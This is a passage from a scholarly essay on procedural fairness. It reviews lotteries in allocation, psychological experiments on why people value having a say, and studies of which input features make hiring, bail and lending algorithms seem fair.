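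Their other argument is about many organisations making similar decisions. They report that over 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of hiring software. Suppose four employers each have 25 interviews to offer, and the same 100 people, with equal claims, apply to all four. If the employers use the same ranking, the same 25 people get every interview and 75 get none. If each employer holds its own lottery, an applicant's chance of missing out every time is 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent, so about 68 people get at least one interview, although the employers still offer 100 in total.

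This argument objects to a pattern in who ends up with what, so it is about outcomes. A consequentialist can accept it without believing that a lottery has any value of its own. The argument also supports remedies other than lotteries. Four employers that looked for different qualities would spread their interviews more widely without drawing lots.

Drawing lots leads to worse outcomes when some candidates really are better than others. Jain and colleagues measured this loss with Swiss records from 2003 on 78,294 unemployed people who had not received help such as training. They imagined a programme with places for a quarter of these people, intended for those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Of the whole group, 44 per cent stayed unemployed that long. Among the quarter whom the models ranked most at risk, 63.3 per cent did on average, so the predictions were useful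 but often wrong.

Half the places then went to the people with the highest scores, and the rest went by weighted lottery to people near the cut-off. With 250 places for 1,000 people, for example, the top 125 would get places automatically and the next 250 would enter a draw for the other 125. This reduced the programme's success in reaching the right people by only 0.8 per cent.

Another method used disagreement between models to decide who entered a lottery. Jain and colleagues trained eleven versions of a model, each on a random half of the training data. People ranked in the top quarter by all eleven got a place, while those ranked there by only some entered a lottery, with chances that depended on how many did so. For one type of model, the lottery allocated 32 per cent of the places, and its use lowered the share of places going to the long-term unemployed from 64.3 to 64.1 per cent.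 For a less stable type, the lottery allocated 74 per cent of the places, and the share fell from 62.9 to 61.5 per cent.

These losses are small, but uncertainty alone doesn't justify a lottery. If the programme's only aim is to reach the people most likely to stay unemployed, it should still choose those with the highest estimated risk, however rough the estimates, because they are still the best guess. Jain and colleagues suggest that the lost benefit may sometimes be illusory because the predictions are so imprecise. Uncertainty does reduce the expected benefit lost by using a lottery, which makes a lottery easier to justify for someone who already thinks that people near the cut-off have a claim to a chance.

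A weighted lottery also needs more information than a ranking does. A programme can choose the top 250 people just by putting claims in order, but to set fair chances it must know how much stronger one claim is than another. There is no agreed scale for comparing, say, a parent's need for work with a young person's. Some philosophers reject Broome's theory for this reason. Jain and colleagues answer that every way of allocating scarce goods depends on contestable choices about what to measure. They are right, but an equal lottery among people whose claims are too close to compare would avoid much of the problem.

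They also offer their proposal to people who care only about utility. Anyone who thinks it fairer for a qualified candidate to have a chance can count satisfied claims as one of the things to maximise. Such a person would give up the lottery when it sacrificed too much other good, and so would Broome, who would save five people rather than one without tossing a coin. But Broome would still say that the person left behind had a claim which the greater good overrode, while someone who merely adds satisfied claims to the total would say that the loss has already been counted and the person has no further complaint.

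Jain and colleagues don't recommend lotteries for every decision. Criminal courts should try to find out whether each defendant is guilty, and acquitting one defendant doesn't prevent them from acquitting another. The same is true of a platform deciding whether a video breaks its rules, or a bank that can lend to everyone likely to repay. The people they turn down may have a claim to a hearing, but they don't have a claim to a lottery.

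## Do people value a fair hearing for its own sake or for what it gets them?

Experiments can help to answer whether a man would want a hearing from a bank that will rightly refuse him anyway, and why, though whether the bank owes him one is a moral question. Psychologists have studied why people want a hearing since the 1970s and have two main explanations. One is that a hearing gives people some control over the result. The other is that people take it as a sign that they matter.

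### Control over the result

The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker developed the first explanation in the 1970s. According to *Procedural Justice*, Bobocel and Gosse's history of this research, Thibaut and Walker divided a dispute into two phases, the presentation of evidence and the verdict. Parties have process control if they present their own evidence, and outcome control if they have a say in the verdict.

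Thibaut and Walker ran simulated disputes under different procedures. In an adversarial procedure, like that of American courts, each side presents its own case. In an inquisitorial procedure, like those common in continental Europe, the court controls the evidence. Participants preferred the adversarial procedure and thought it fairer, even though a third party gives the verdict in both.

Thibaut and Walker concluded that people want process control because it gives them indirect control over the outcome, rather than because they like putting their case for its own sake. A loan applicant can't approve his own loan, but he can make approval more likely by showing the bank his latest payslips.

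Thibaut and Walker's model is compatible with two motives. They thought disputants wanted an equitable outcome, meaning the one they were due. Later critics described the model as one of self-interest, in which people want to win. Someone who wants to pay exactly what he owes has the first motive but not the second. People with either motive value a hearing as a means to a decision, but an experiment that rules out one motive may not rule out the other.

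### Leventhal's six criteria

In 1980 the social psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed that people judge procedures for sharing out rewards, such as pay, by six rules. Two of the rules directly concern accuracy, and three others concern it in part.

| Rule | What a fair procedure does | Does the rule concern accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Treats different people, and the same people at different times, alike | Partly: erratic decisions can't all be right, but a consistent rule can be consistently wrong |
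| Bias suppression | Keeps out self-interest and narrow preconceptions | Partly: bias causes mistakes, but people may also object to a biased judge who gets the answer right |
| Accuracy | Uses as much good information and informed opinion as possible | Yes |
| Correctability | Provides ways to change or reverse wrong decisions | Yes |
| Representativeness | Reflects the concerns of everyone affected | Partly: those affected know relevant facts, but may also want recognition |
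| Ethicality | Fits the moral values of the person judging it | No |

Leventhal was mostly speculating, but later research supported his list. In 1986, for example, the psychologist Jerald Greenberg asked managers what had made their own performance evaluations fair or unfair. They mentioned the ability to appeal and the consistent use of standards, which both match Leventhal's rules, as well as two-way communication.

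Like Thibaut and Walker, Leventhal assumed that people care about fair procedures because these make fair outcomes more likely. His ethicality rule, that a procedure should fit the moral values people already hold, doesn't sit well with this assumption. Someone who thinks it wrong for police to lie to get a search warrant may object even when the search turns up the murder weapon. The rule also explains little about what people find fair, because it doesn't specify those values.

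### Standing in a group

The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered the second explanation in 1988. In their group-value model, people learn from a procedure how a group regards them, and this affects their sense of who they are and what they are worth. If the platform's moderators read the woman's reply but still remove her video, she learns that the platform takes her seriously. The relational theory in philosophy builds on this idea.

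In 1992 Tyler and Lind extended the model to explain why people accept authority. Tyler's research found that people want a decision-maker to be neutral, to have good intentions towards them, and to treat them politely and with respect for their rights. In an early study of encounters with the police, Tyler and Folger found that citizens were more satisfied when officers recognised their right to call on the police and be taken seriously. This held whether or not they got a ticket.

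Lind and Tyler also predicted that people would judge a single decision mainly by its result and an institution mainly by its procedures. Surveys of employees and citizens have broadly supported this, but the pattern fits both explanations. Someone deciding whether to stay loyal to an employer takes a longer view than someone looking at this year's pay rise, and even an employee who cares only about money has reason to ask how the firm will set next year's pay. Lind and Tyler themselves thought that both motives operate side by side.

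### A say that comes too late

Having a say usually brings some influence, so the two explanations often predict the same thing. To tell them apart, researchers had to separate having a say from its effects. Robert Folger, who in 1977 gave "voice" its present meaning in this research, independently varied whether people could express an opinion about how rewards were shared out and whether an unfair share improved. Bobocel and Gosse report that later studies repeatedly found that people allowed to give their views thought the procedure fairer and accepted the outcome more readily, even when it was bad. In 1979 Folger and colleagues named this the "fair process effect".

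But someone who argues his case and loses may still have had a better chance of winning than someone who kept silent, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that voice was useless. A stronger test of whether people value voice for its own sake needs voice that can't affect the decision.

Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in 1990. Some students could give their views before the experimenter set a goal for their task, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students with a say beforehand gave the highest fairness ratings, but those with a say afterwards still gave higher ratings than those with none. Students' sense of control explained only part of the effect of having a say.

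If people valued voice only as a way to influence the decision, they wouldn't value it after the decision was made. So a purely instrumental model can't explain why voice after the decision raised the ratings, if the students understood that the decision was final. It is uncertain whether they did. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) cites research in which people given a say after a decision often thought that it might still make some difference. They might also expect their comments to influence the next decision, which would be a different instrumental reason to value voice.

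Lind and Tyler's account could also explain why people value early voice more than late voice, because asking for someone's opinion before making up your mind is more respectful than asking afterward. The gap between early and late voice therefore can't be treated as the instrumental share of the effect.

### Does voice make people expect to win?

Hildreth and colleagues tested the instrumental model more directly by asking people how likely they thought they were to get what they wanted. In their first experiment, 129 students had five minutes to think of uses for a cardboard box. The half a judge found most creative would supposedly win $5. Some students could then explain in writing why their ideas were creative. The experimenter told the others that participants normally did this but that they would write about their hometowns instead.

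Students who had made their case were more confident of winning, although giving everyone a say can't raise everyone's chances when only half can win. This supports part of Thibaut and Walker's theory. Students who had made their case also rated the procedure as fairer, at 6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale. But the increase in confidence didn't explain the increase in perceived fairness. The correlation between the two was only 0.035, so students who expected to win were hardly more likely than others to call the procedure fair.

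A second experiment, with 355 participants, measured how respected and valued people felt. It also added a group who wrote about their hometowns without being told that anyone got to make a case.

| | Perceived fairness (1–8) | Feeling respected (1–8) |
|---|---|---|
| Had a say | 6.58 | 5.63 |
| Had no say, and heard nothing about one | 6.28 | 5.49 |
| Had no say, and heard that others normally did | 6.09 | 5.23 |

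Feeling respected statistically explained part of the difference in perceived fairness between people who were given a say and people who knew they had been denied a say that others usually got. It didn't do so when Hildreth and colleagues compared the first group with people who had heard nothing about a say. The experiment's evidence for the relational model therefore comes mainly from people who knew they had been denied a say. They may have resented the denial more than the first group enjoyed the opportunity.

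Hildreth and colleagues measured feelings of respect but didn't vary them independently, so some participants may have felt respected because they already thought the procedure was fair. The two questionnaires also overlap, since one covers how fairly the experimenter treated people and the other covers whether the experimenter cared about them.

The experiments also don't rule out one version of the instrumental model. They tested whether people find voice fair because they expect to win, but people might find it fair because they expect the judge to reach the right answer. A student with poor ideas could think that explaining them would help the judge see their true worth, and still expect to lose. One of the fairness questions was whether the judge would evaluate the work fairly, which people could easily take to be about accuracy.

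Another experiment, *Action or opportunity*, separated having the chance to speak from using it. Among 100 undergraduates, having the opportunity predicted perceived fairness, but speaking did not. This counts against the idea that people value a hearing mainly because they enjoy expressing themselves. It fits the relational model, since an invitation to speak can show respect even if nobody accepts it. But an unused opportunity can also have instrumental value, because it is available if needed.

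Another approach is to vary how often the system makes mistakes. If people want appeals only to correct errors, they should value appeals more when errors are common. But *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) found no such increase among American job seekers.

### When the result is bad

Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 independent samples and found that procedures usually matter most to people when the outcome is bad. In one of the experiments, Greenberg paid people fairly or unfairly for clerical work, and varied how validly he measured their performance and how considerately he treated them. People stole the most money when unfair pay came with an unfair procedure. A survey of 1,100 bank employees found a similar pattern in how committed they felt to the bank.

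The pattern also appeared in German, Dutch and Hong Kong samples, but its strength is unclear. Brockner and Wiesenfeld decided against a meta-analysis, which would have combined the results into one estimate, because the studies measured such different reactions. Their table details only studies that found a significant interaction on at least one main measure. In their second experiment, Hildreth and colleagues told participants at random that they had won or lost. The effect of voice on participants' feelings about the experiment did not differ significantly between winners and losers.

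Both explanations can account for the usual pattern. People who lose have more reason to look for signs of whether the group still values them, and to ask whether the same procedure would give them a better chance next time.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld found the opposite pattern in a few studies, mostly ones that measured how people evaluated themselves. In these studies, the outcome made more difference when the procedure was fair. A likely reason is that a job applicant can blame a rejection on a careless interview, but after a thorough interview he has to consider whether the employer was right. This complicates Lind and Tyler's account, because a fair procedure may assure someone that he belongs while lowering his opinion of his own ability.

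Telling people that a process is fair may do little for them. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment with 329 students in 39 courses at a German university. Students listed the presentation or project topics they preferred. They then heard that either a lecturer or an AI system had allocated the topics, and in about half the courses they also heard that the process was fair. Neither statement affected perceived fairness, trust, satisfaction or outrage. Their reactions were strongly associated with how favourable they found their own topic.

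This doesn't refute the fair process effect, because every student had stated preferences before the allocation, and Esch and colleagues varied a claim about fairness, not the procedure. They also didn't assign good and bad topics at random, so feeling badly treated may have led students to rate their topics lower.

### People who are sure of the right answer

Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, argued that people care little about procedure when they have a "moral mandate", a strong position that they hold out of moral conviction and that expresses who they are. In a first survey, 61 students agreed strongly that justice requires courts to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but they were neutral on average about tolerating the acquittal of some guilty people for lack of proof.

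Another 136 students then read a newspaper story about a murder trial. It came in twelve versions, which varied three things:

- The story made it clear that the defendant was guilty, made it clear that he was innocent, or left the matter open.
- A detective seeking a search warrant either told the truth about an informer or lied. When he told the truth, the trial judge later excluded the evidence from the search. When he lied, the jury saw it.
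- The jury convicted or acquitted.

Students' ratings of how fair the outcome was depended much more on whether the verdict matched the defendant's guilt or innocence, which explained 41 per cent of the variation, than on the detective's conduct, which explained 3 per cent. The detective's conduct seemed to matter only when guilt was unclear, and even then the result fell just short of statistical significance.

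A second experiment, with 123 students, used a more extreme contrast, between a defendant executed after a proper trial and one shot dead by a victim's father on his way into court. When students knew that the defendant was guilty, or knew that he was innocent, they didn't rate his death as significantly fairer after a trial than after a shooting. When they were unsure, they rated it fairer after the trial (0.35 on a scale from −4 to +4) than after the shooting (−1.29).

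These are ratings of the outcome, so it isn't surprising that the outcome dominated them. When Skitka and Houston asked in the first trial experiment whether the investigation and trial were fair, the detective's conduct explained 17 per cent of the variation in answers and the match between guilt and verdict explained 14 per cent. The students had noticed the lie and objected to it. But a wrong verdict also lowered their opinion of the procedure, even when the detective had been honest. People seem to infer from a result they reject that the procedure was at fault.

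The experiments can't show that procedure has no effect when guilt is clear. The first trial experiment had only about eleven students for each version of the story, so it could easily have missed a small effect. The students also judged as outside observers, and a guilty defendant might care more about getting a trial than they did.

These results make sense for an observer who cares only about accuracy, because a trial is a way of finding out who is guilty and adds nothing for someone who already knows. But in real cases people are often certain and wrong, and on Skitka and Houston's account their certainty will make them least willing to defend the procedure that might correct them.

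Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen found something similar outside the laboratory when they surveyed a national sample about Elián González, a five-year-old Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami fought his father for custody. Federal officers eventually took the boy by force, and he returned to Cuba. The strength of people's moral convictions about the case predicted whether they later thought the government had acted fairly. Their earlier opinion of its procedures did not significantly improve the prediction. Skitka and Mullen later defended this line of research in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns* (2008), but conceded that earlier views of procedure do sometimes predict later ones, even among people with strong moral convictions about the outcome.

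*Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* describes a larger experiment, with about 600 participants, that suggests a more moderate conclusion. The experiment varied whether participants morally agreed with an act that the police punished, and whether the police followed fair procedures. Moral agreement affected the perceived legitimacy of the police about three times as much as fair procedures did. Fair procedures still raised perceived legitimacy, by a similar amount whether or not participants agreed with the act.

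### Anger at wrongdoing

In Skitka's studies, moral conviction competes with concern for procedure, but it can also be the source of that concern. Cropanzano and colleagues (2001) describe three explanations of why people care about justice at work: they benefit from it, they learn about their relationships from it, or they value it as a moral virtue. Folger developed the third explanation into an account he called "deonance", from the Greek word for duty, which holds that people react to wrongdoing because it breaks a moral rule, even if it does them no harm and the victim is a stranger.

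Turillo, Folger and colleagues tested whether people value fairness for its own sake in *Is Virtue Its Own Reward?* (2002). Participants gave up some of their own money to punish someone who had tried to treat another person unfairly, although they had nothing material to gain. They may have enjoyed the revenge, but that doesn't show they acted only for the pleasure, because people would hardly enjoy punishing a stranger for unfairness unless they already minded the unfairness.

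Alternatively, the observers may have minded the harm to the victim rather than the broken rule. In the experiment reported in *‘I can see that it’s bad for them’*, about 300 people read about an encounter with the police. Those who read a version with unfair treatment thought the encounter did more emotional harm and made the victim feel more excluded. An observer who is angry about a missing hearing may therefore be angry about its effects. A clean test of deonance would need a wrong that the victim never notices and that harms nobody, such as an official secretly throwing away a letter of objection that could not have succeeded. If observers still condemned the official and didn't suspect hidden harm, Folger's account would explain this better than either of the older models.

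### What "non-instrumental" means in these studies

Psychologists usually call a motive non-instrumental when it doesn't concern the decision. Philosophers use the word more strictly. If a person wants a hearing because it makes him feel respected, they would call his motive instrumental, since the hearing is a means to the feeling.

In Lind and Tyler's group-value model, people want fair procedures because these inform them about their standing and support their sense of self-worth. Those are consequences, even though Bobocel and Gosse write that, for Lind and Tyler, procedures can "themselves serve as an end". A utilitarian could accept every finding about being heard after the decision is made and count the feeling of respect among the benefits of a hearing.

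| Why someone wants a hearing | In the psychologists' sense | Is the hearing a means to something else? | Is the reason consequentialist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It might change the decision" | Instrumental | Yes | It can be |
| "It makes me feel respected" | Non-instrumental | Yes | It can be |
| "Being heard is good in itself" | Non-instrumental | No | It can be |
| "They owe me a hearing, even if denying it would do more good" | Non-instrumental | No | No |

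The experiments on late voice are evidence that the first reason isn't the only one, but they don't show which of the other three applies.

*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) is about algorithms that repeatedly choose among options on behalf of several parties while learning what each option is worth. The paper credits Tyler and Lind with demonstrating that people "inherently value having a voice", mentions Rawls's pure procedural justice in the next sentence, and from there presents representation as an objective that is valuable in its own right. But Tyler and Lind explained the value of voice by its effect on people's sense of standing, so their research doesn't show that representation is valuable in its own right. That claim may still be true, but it needs a moral argument.

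The example of sham hearings helps separate the desire to feel respected from the desire to be respected. The social psychologist Ronald Cohen, quoted in *Procedural Justice and Prison Legitimacy*, warned that giving people the impression that their opinions count can create "illusions of control" and "illusions of dignity". A prisoner who wants only to feel respected gets what he wants from a governor who convincingly pretends to listen, but one who wants to be respected has been cheated, even if he never finds out.

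Most people would probably say that they want to be listened to, not just to feel heard. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) offers slight evidence for this. Participants in the study gave interviews, voted or did both as part of a group decision. Afterwards, they linked feeling heard to being able to express themselves and to seeing how the process had used their contributions. The feeling seems to depend partly on believing that someone took notice. But this doesn't prove that people care more about being listened to than about feeling heard, because someone who wants only the feeling also needs to believe that the listening is real. A better test would be to describe two officials in advance, one who listens carefully but seems bored and one who seems fascinated but ignores every word, and ask people which one they would want to decide their case. They would be told that both officials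 would reach the same decision.

A consequentialist can also value being heard for itself, so choosing the bored official would not make someone a non-consequentialist. To find out whether people think a hearing is owed to each person, researchers would have to ask about cases like Clare's, in which an official could get five people a fair hearing by denying one to somebody else. Folger, Lind and Hildreth varied whether people had a say themselves, but did not ask them about such cases.

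## Can it be unfair to use information that makes a decision more accurate?

A court might predict more accurately which defendants will reoffend if it considered their age. A young defendant could object that he can't help being young. His complaint is about what the court considers, which is part of the decision process, but giving him a hearing would not resolve it. Since 2018, computer scientists have studied such complaints by asking people which facts, or "features", an algorithm may fairly use.

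### Scoring an algorithm by its inputs

In 2018, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, proposed a way to measure the fairness of an algorithm's process from its inputs. They worked with two sets of American records. One covered defendants in Broward County, Florida, whose risk of reoffending had been scored by a commercial tool called COMPAS. The other covered people whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of a crime. For each set, 200 online workers answered three yes-or-no questions about every feature:

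1. Is it fair to use this information?
2. Is it fair to use it if it makes the prediction more accurate?
3. Is it fair to use it if false predictions of high risk then become more common for one group, such as African Americans, than for another?

An algorithm's score is the share of people who accept every feature it uses. Suppose ten people judge an algorithm that uses prior offences and age. Nine accept prior offences, six accept age and five accept both, so the score is 0.5. The basic version of the score uses only answers to the first question. A second version uses answers to the second question for any feature that raises accuracy, and a third uses answers to the third question for any feature that widens the gap between groups.

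People were most willing to accept the use of facts about the current charge and prior offences, less willing to accept juvenile records, and least willing to accept age, sex and race. Acceptance rose when a feature improved accuracy and fell sharply when it widened disparities. Very conservative participants were more accepting than very liberal ones, and disparities reduced acceptance more among the very liberal.

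Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then trained 512 models on the Florida records, one for each possible combination of nine features, and looked for the most accurate model at each level of unfairness. Adding the number of prior offences greatly improved accuracy and reduced fairness only a little. Adding age also greatly improved accuracy, but it required allowing an unfairness of 0.55, meaning that 55 per cent of people objected to at least one feature. They concluded that making a process highly fair unavoidably makes it somewhat less accurate.

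Models with fair inputs also tended to make mistakes at similar rates for white and non-white people. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues explain that the features people accepted had little correlation with race, and warn that this may not hold elsewhere. Part of the pattern is almost automatic, because a model that uses no information treats everyone the same and so has the same error rates for every group.

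Such a model also gets a perfect score for process fairness, since adding a feature can never raise the score. This is a serious weakness, because the score counts objections to using a fact but not to leaving one out. A defendant with no criminal record has good reason to want the court to know that, and a process that left it out would be unfair to him.

### What the answers reveal about people's reasons

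Grgić-Hlača and colleagues link process fairness to deontology and outcome fairness to utilitarianism, but they ask people to consider consequences in two of their three questions. Someone who rejects using age, then accepts it on learning that it improves accuracy, seems to care about consequences, but that doesn't make her a consequentialist. She may think that defendants have a right to be judged on relevant facts, and take the improvement as evidence that age is relevant.

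A person who rejects the use of age whether or not it improves accuracy may believe that nobody should stay in jail for being young. Or he may be a consequentialist who assumes the gain in accuracy is modest, since the question doesn't give its size, and thinks the harm to young defendants outweighs it. Even the plain first question can't isolate non-consequentialist reasons, because people may imagine the effects.

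The third question is also ambiguous, because it describes an unequal distribution of mistakes without saying whether the total number changes. Someone who objects may assume that there will be more mistakes, or may think that each person has an equal claim to protection from them. Asking about a feature that reduced the total number of mistakes but distributed them less equally would help to separate these reasons.

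The researchers also discarded answers from the people, under 5 per cent of the total, whose views moved in the opposite direction to the one expected, such as those who accepted a feature until they heard that it improved accuracy. These exclusions push the average shifts in the expected direction, but they are too few to explain a large shift.

### Eight properties of a feature

*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) examines why people accept some features and reject others. It proposes eight properties that might matter, drawn mostly from law and philosophy. Most of them can support either consequentialist or non-consequentialist grounds, though the paper does not sort them this way.

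| Property | What people rated | Ground it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Whether anyone can assess the information reliably | Either: bad evidence causes mistakes, but people may also feel entitled to be judged on good evidence |
| Relevance | Whether it is relevant to the decision | Either, for similar reasons |
| Privacy | Whether it is private | Mainly non-consequentialist: prying can wrong someone even if it does no further harm |
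| Volitionality | Whether a person can change it by choice | Mainly non-consequentialist: people shouldn't suffer for circumstances they didn't choose |
| Causes the outcome | Whether it can cause a defendant to breach bail | Either: causes may help prediction, or may seem a fairer basis for judging someone |
| Causes a vicious cycle | Whether using it can trap people in worsening circumstances | Mainly consequentialist |
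| Causes disparity | Whether using it can harm legally protected groups | Either: the harm is a consequence, but equality may be the reason for objecting |
| Caused by group membership | Whether belonging to a protected group can cause it | Mainly non-consequentialist: using it may penalise people for who they are |

A consequentialist can also care about the properties marked "mainly non-consequentialist". For example, basing decisions on facts that people can change gives them a reason to behave better.

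In the main survey, 576 Americans were asked to imagine judges using each of ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects to decide on bail. In the group of 196 online workers, 95 per cent thought it fair to use the current charges, and 71 per cent thought it unfair to use education and behaviour at school. Most people rejected five of the ten, although none of these was race or sex. In a pilot survey, the most common reason people gave was relevance, cited in 74 per cent of answers.

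Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then tested whether a simple statistical model could predict each fairness judgement from the same person's ratings of the eight properties. The model was right 88 per cent of the time for the online workers, while always guessing "fair" would have been right about 57 per cent of the time. The two properties most closely tied to discrimination didn't significantly improve the predictions.

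The same formula worked for most people, so Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that people reason similarly about fairness but disagree about the facts, such as whether living in a dangerous neighbourhood causes crime. If so, better evidence might settle some moral disputes. But people's views about fairness could also shape what they believe about the facts. For example, people who dislike judging defendants by their school grades may call grades irrelevant for that reason. The researchers found that asking about fairness barely changed how people rated the properties, but people may have had fairness in mind without being asked.

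Later studies tested how widely these judgements are shared. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020) surveyed 329 Americans about the use of algorithms in bail decisions. People on the left generally rated using an algorithm as less fair, whatever feature it used, but people across the political spectrum ranked the features in a similar order. Personal experience of the legal setting also affected the ratings. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that a follow-up by Michele Albach and James Wright found mostly consistent judgements across six settings, from bail to hospital resources.

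Belitz, Jiang and Bosch, in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, automate the choice of features by maximising accuracy minus a penalty for unfairness, which they measure with six statistical metrics. This is easier to apply than a survey, but statistical metrics can't account for the objection that a fact is private or beyond someone's control.

### Judging an algorithm that has just rejected you

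Most people in these surveys had nothing at stake. Estornell, Zhang and colleagues addressed this with an experiment on paid online work, reported in *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness* (2024). They told 114 "selectors" that an algorithm would hire people to identify dog breeds in photographs, and asked each to recommend one of two algorithms. They told 1,404 "workers" that an algorithm recommended by a selector would decide whether to hire them.

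| Algorithm | Information used | Accuracy, smaller gaps | Accuracy, larger gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performance on a test with ten photographs | 88.4% | 73.0% |
| 2 | Test performance, eyesight and age | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| 3 | All of these, plus parents' occupation and income | 94.7% | 94.7% |

Estornell and colleagues made up the algorithms and their accuracy figures, hired workers at random, and told everyone the truth afterwards. Because hiring was random, the hired and rejected workers should have been alike on average.

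Selectors strongly favoured the more accurate algorithm and usually also called it fairer, even when it used parents' income. They had been asked to choose a hiring tool, which may have encouraged them to think mainly about performance. A reminder about fairness made no significant difference.

Workers who were hired were roughly indifferent between the algorithms. Rejected workers who saw the accuracy figures were more satisfied with Algorithms 2 and 3 than with Algorithm 1 and thought the decisions about them were more justified, but their ratings of the procedure's fairness did not differ significantly. These results therefore don't show that accuracy made the process seem fairer to them.

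The researchers also gave each worker a dollar and asked whether they would share it with the selector. When rejected workers didn't know the accuracy figures, fewer shared if Algorithm 3 had supposedly judged them than if Algorithm 1 or 2 had. When they did know the figures, sharing was least common with Algorithm 1. They seem to have disliked the use of their parents' income until they had a reason to think it improved accuracy. They minded less about eyesight and age, which they couldn't control but could see were relevant.

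These reactions again fit more than one ground. A worker may accept the use of parents' income because better hiring has better consequences, or because she concludes from the accuracy figure that the information is relevant. The stakes were also low, since rejection cost a worker only 50 cents.

Workers with poor eyesight rated their experience about one point lower on a five-point scale than other workers. Having parents with low incomes made little difference. The eyesight result seems to support Estornell and colleagues' expectation that people would object more to features that counted against them, but people who see badly may simply have disliked a task that involved studying photographs. Only workers facing Algorithm 2 or 3 reported their eyesight, so those with poor eyesight can't be compared with workers who saw equally badly but faced an algorithm that ignored it.

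### Adjusting an algorithm to equalise results

Engineers often adjust an algorithm to make its results more equal between groups, instead of removing features. This can make the distribution seem fairer but the process seem less fair. Suppose a lender requires a score of 60 from one group and 65 from another so that it approves the same proportion of each. Two applicants from different groups who both score 62 would then get different decisions, which seems to break Leventhal's rule of consistency.

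In *Do the Ends Justify the Means* (2021), Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues argue that five technical criteria of fairness differ in how far they promote distributive fairness. They also offer a framework, based on Leventhal's rules, for deciding when each criterion suits the demands of procedural fairness. They warn organisations that applying one criterion everywhere will damage people's trust. Their framework leaves out voice, which is not among Leventhal's rules.

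Experiments suggest that people often prefer algorithms with equal error rates across groups. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which people preferred child-protection algorithms that detected maltreatment equally well in each group and raised false alarms at equal rates. In another, people preferred bail algorithms with equal rates of false alarms. But these preferences don't show whether people think an algorithm's process is fairer or only its results.

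Lima and colleagues studied a more controversial adjustment in two experiments with 1,193 people, one about hiring and one about bail. Some participants read about an algorithm that favoured historically marginalised groups when candidates or defendants were otherwise similar. Others read about an algorithm that favoured historically privileged groups, one that treated everyone equally regardless of group, or one whose treatment of groups was not described.

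People of all political views and backgrounds approved of algorithms that treated everyone equally and condemned those that favoured the privileged, but they disagreed about algorithms that favoured the marginalised. In hiring, liberals rated these as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated them as badly as favouring the privileged. In bail decisions, views divided by race, and racial minorities approved while members of the dominant racial group did not. Telling participants about historical injustice in hiring or bail didn't change their views of the algorithms.

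Lima and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to different beliefs about which groups, if any, are marginalised. People can share the principle that like cases deserve like treatment and still disagree about the algorithm. Someone who thinks, as Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach do, that past injustice makes two applicants relevantly different can see the adjustment as part of treating them fairly, while someone who sees no such difference will think it breaks the principle. Supporters of the adjustment may also have a consequentialist reason, such as reducing inequality, or a non-consequentialist one, such as redressing a wrong.

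### Can a formula define a fair computation?

Other researchers try to define a fair process mathematically instead of asking people about it. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, start with a diagram in which arrows show how one fact affects another. An arrow from sex to income, for example, may represent discrimination. Their method has four steps:

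1. Mark the arrows that represent something objectionable.
2. Train a model on the data as they are, with no fairness constraint.
3. When making predictions, send the same fixed value along each objectionable arrow for everyone, and leave the other arrows alone.
4. Choose the fixed values that give the least advantaged people the best predicted results on average.

The third step addresses a fault that Tang and colleagues found in earlier methods. Those methods cancelled the total effect of discrimination by changing the model as a whole, which could also strengthen or weaken the effects of unobjectionable facts for no good reason. Tang and colleagues call this "disguised procedural unfairness".

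They tested the method on census records, using a model that predicted who had a high income. The method treated everyone as married wherever marital status directly affected the prediction. This raised women's approval rates, whereas an earlier method had reduced the already low rate for women with low incomes.

Tang and colleagues say Rawls's pure procedural justice inspired their method, but the method fits that idea poorly. Pure procedural justice allows no independent standard for the result, yet the method's fourth step selects a procedure by its results for the least advantaged. Whether a person in the census had a high income also doesn't depend on the model, so there is an independent standard for its predictions. Rawls did want inequalities to benefit the least advantaged, but he meant this as a principle for a society's main institutions, so applying it to a single lender's software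 needs a further argument.

The fourth step may also achieve less than it seems to. Suppose a lender's score adds 3 points for being married. Treating everyone as married instead of single raises every score by 3 points, so if the lender has 100 loans to offer, the same 100 people get them either way. Unmarried applicants benefit because marital status no longer separates them from the rest. The choice between married and single can affect who gets a loan only in more complicated models, where being married counts for more with some applicants than with others. And someone still has to decide which arrows are objectionable, which is the moral question that survey respondents were asked.

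Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, proposes a much simpler test. A procedure treats people equally, Hinsch argues, if its predictions are equally trustworthy for every demographic group. Suppose a bank refuses everyone whom its software expects to default:

| | Refused, would have defaulted | Refused, would have repaid | Approved, will default | Approved, will repay |
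|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 50 | 450 |
| Group B | 160 | 40 | 80 | 720 |

In both groups, 80 per cent of refusals and 90 per cent of approvals are correct, so the software passes Hinsch's test. But the bank refuses 18 per cent of the reliable borrowers in group A (100 of 550) and only 5 per cent of those in group B (40 of 760).

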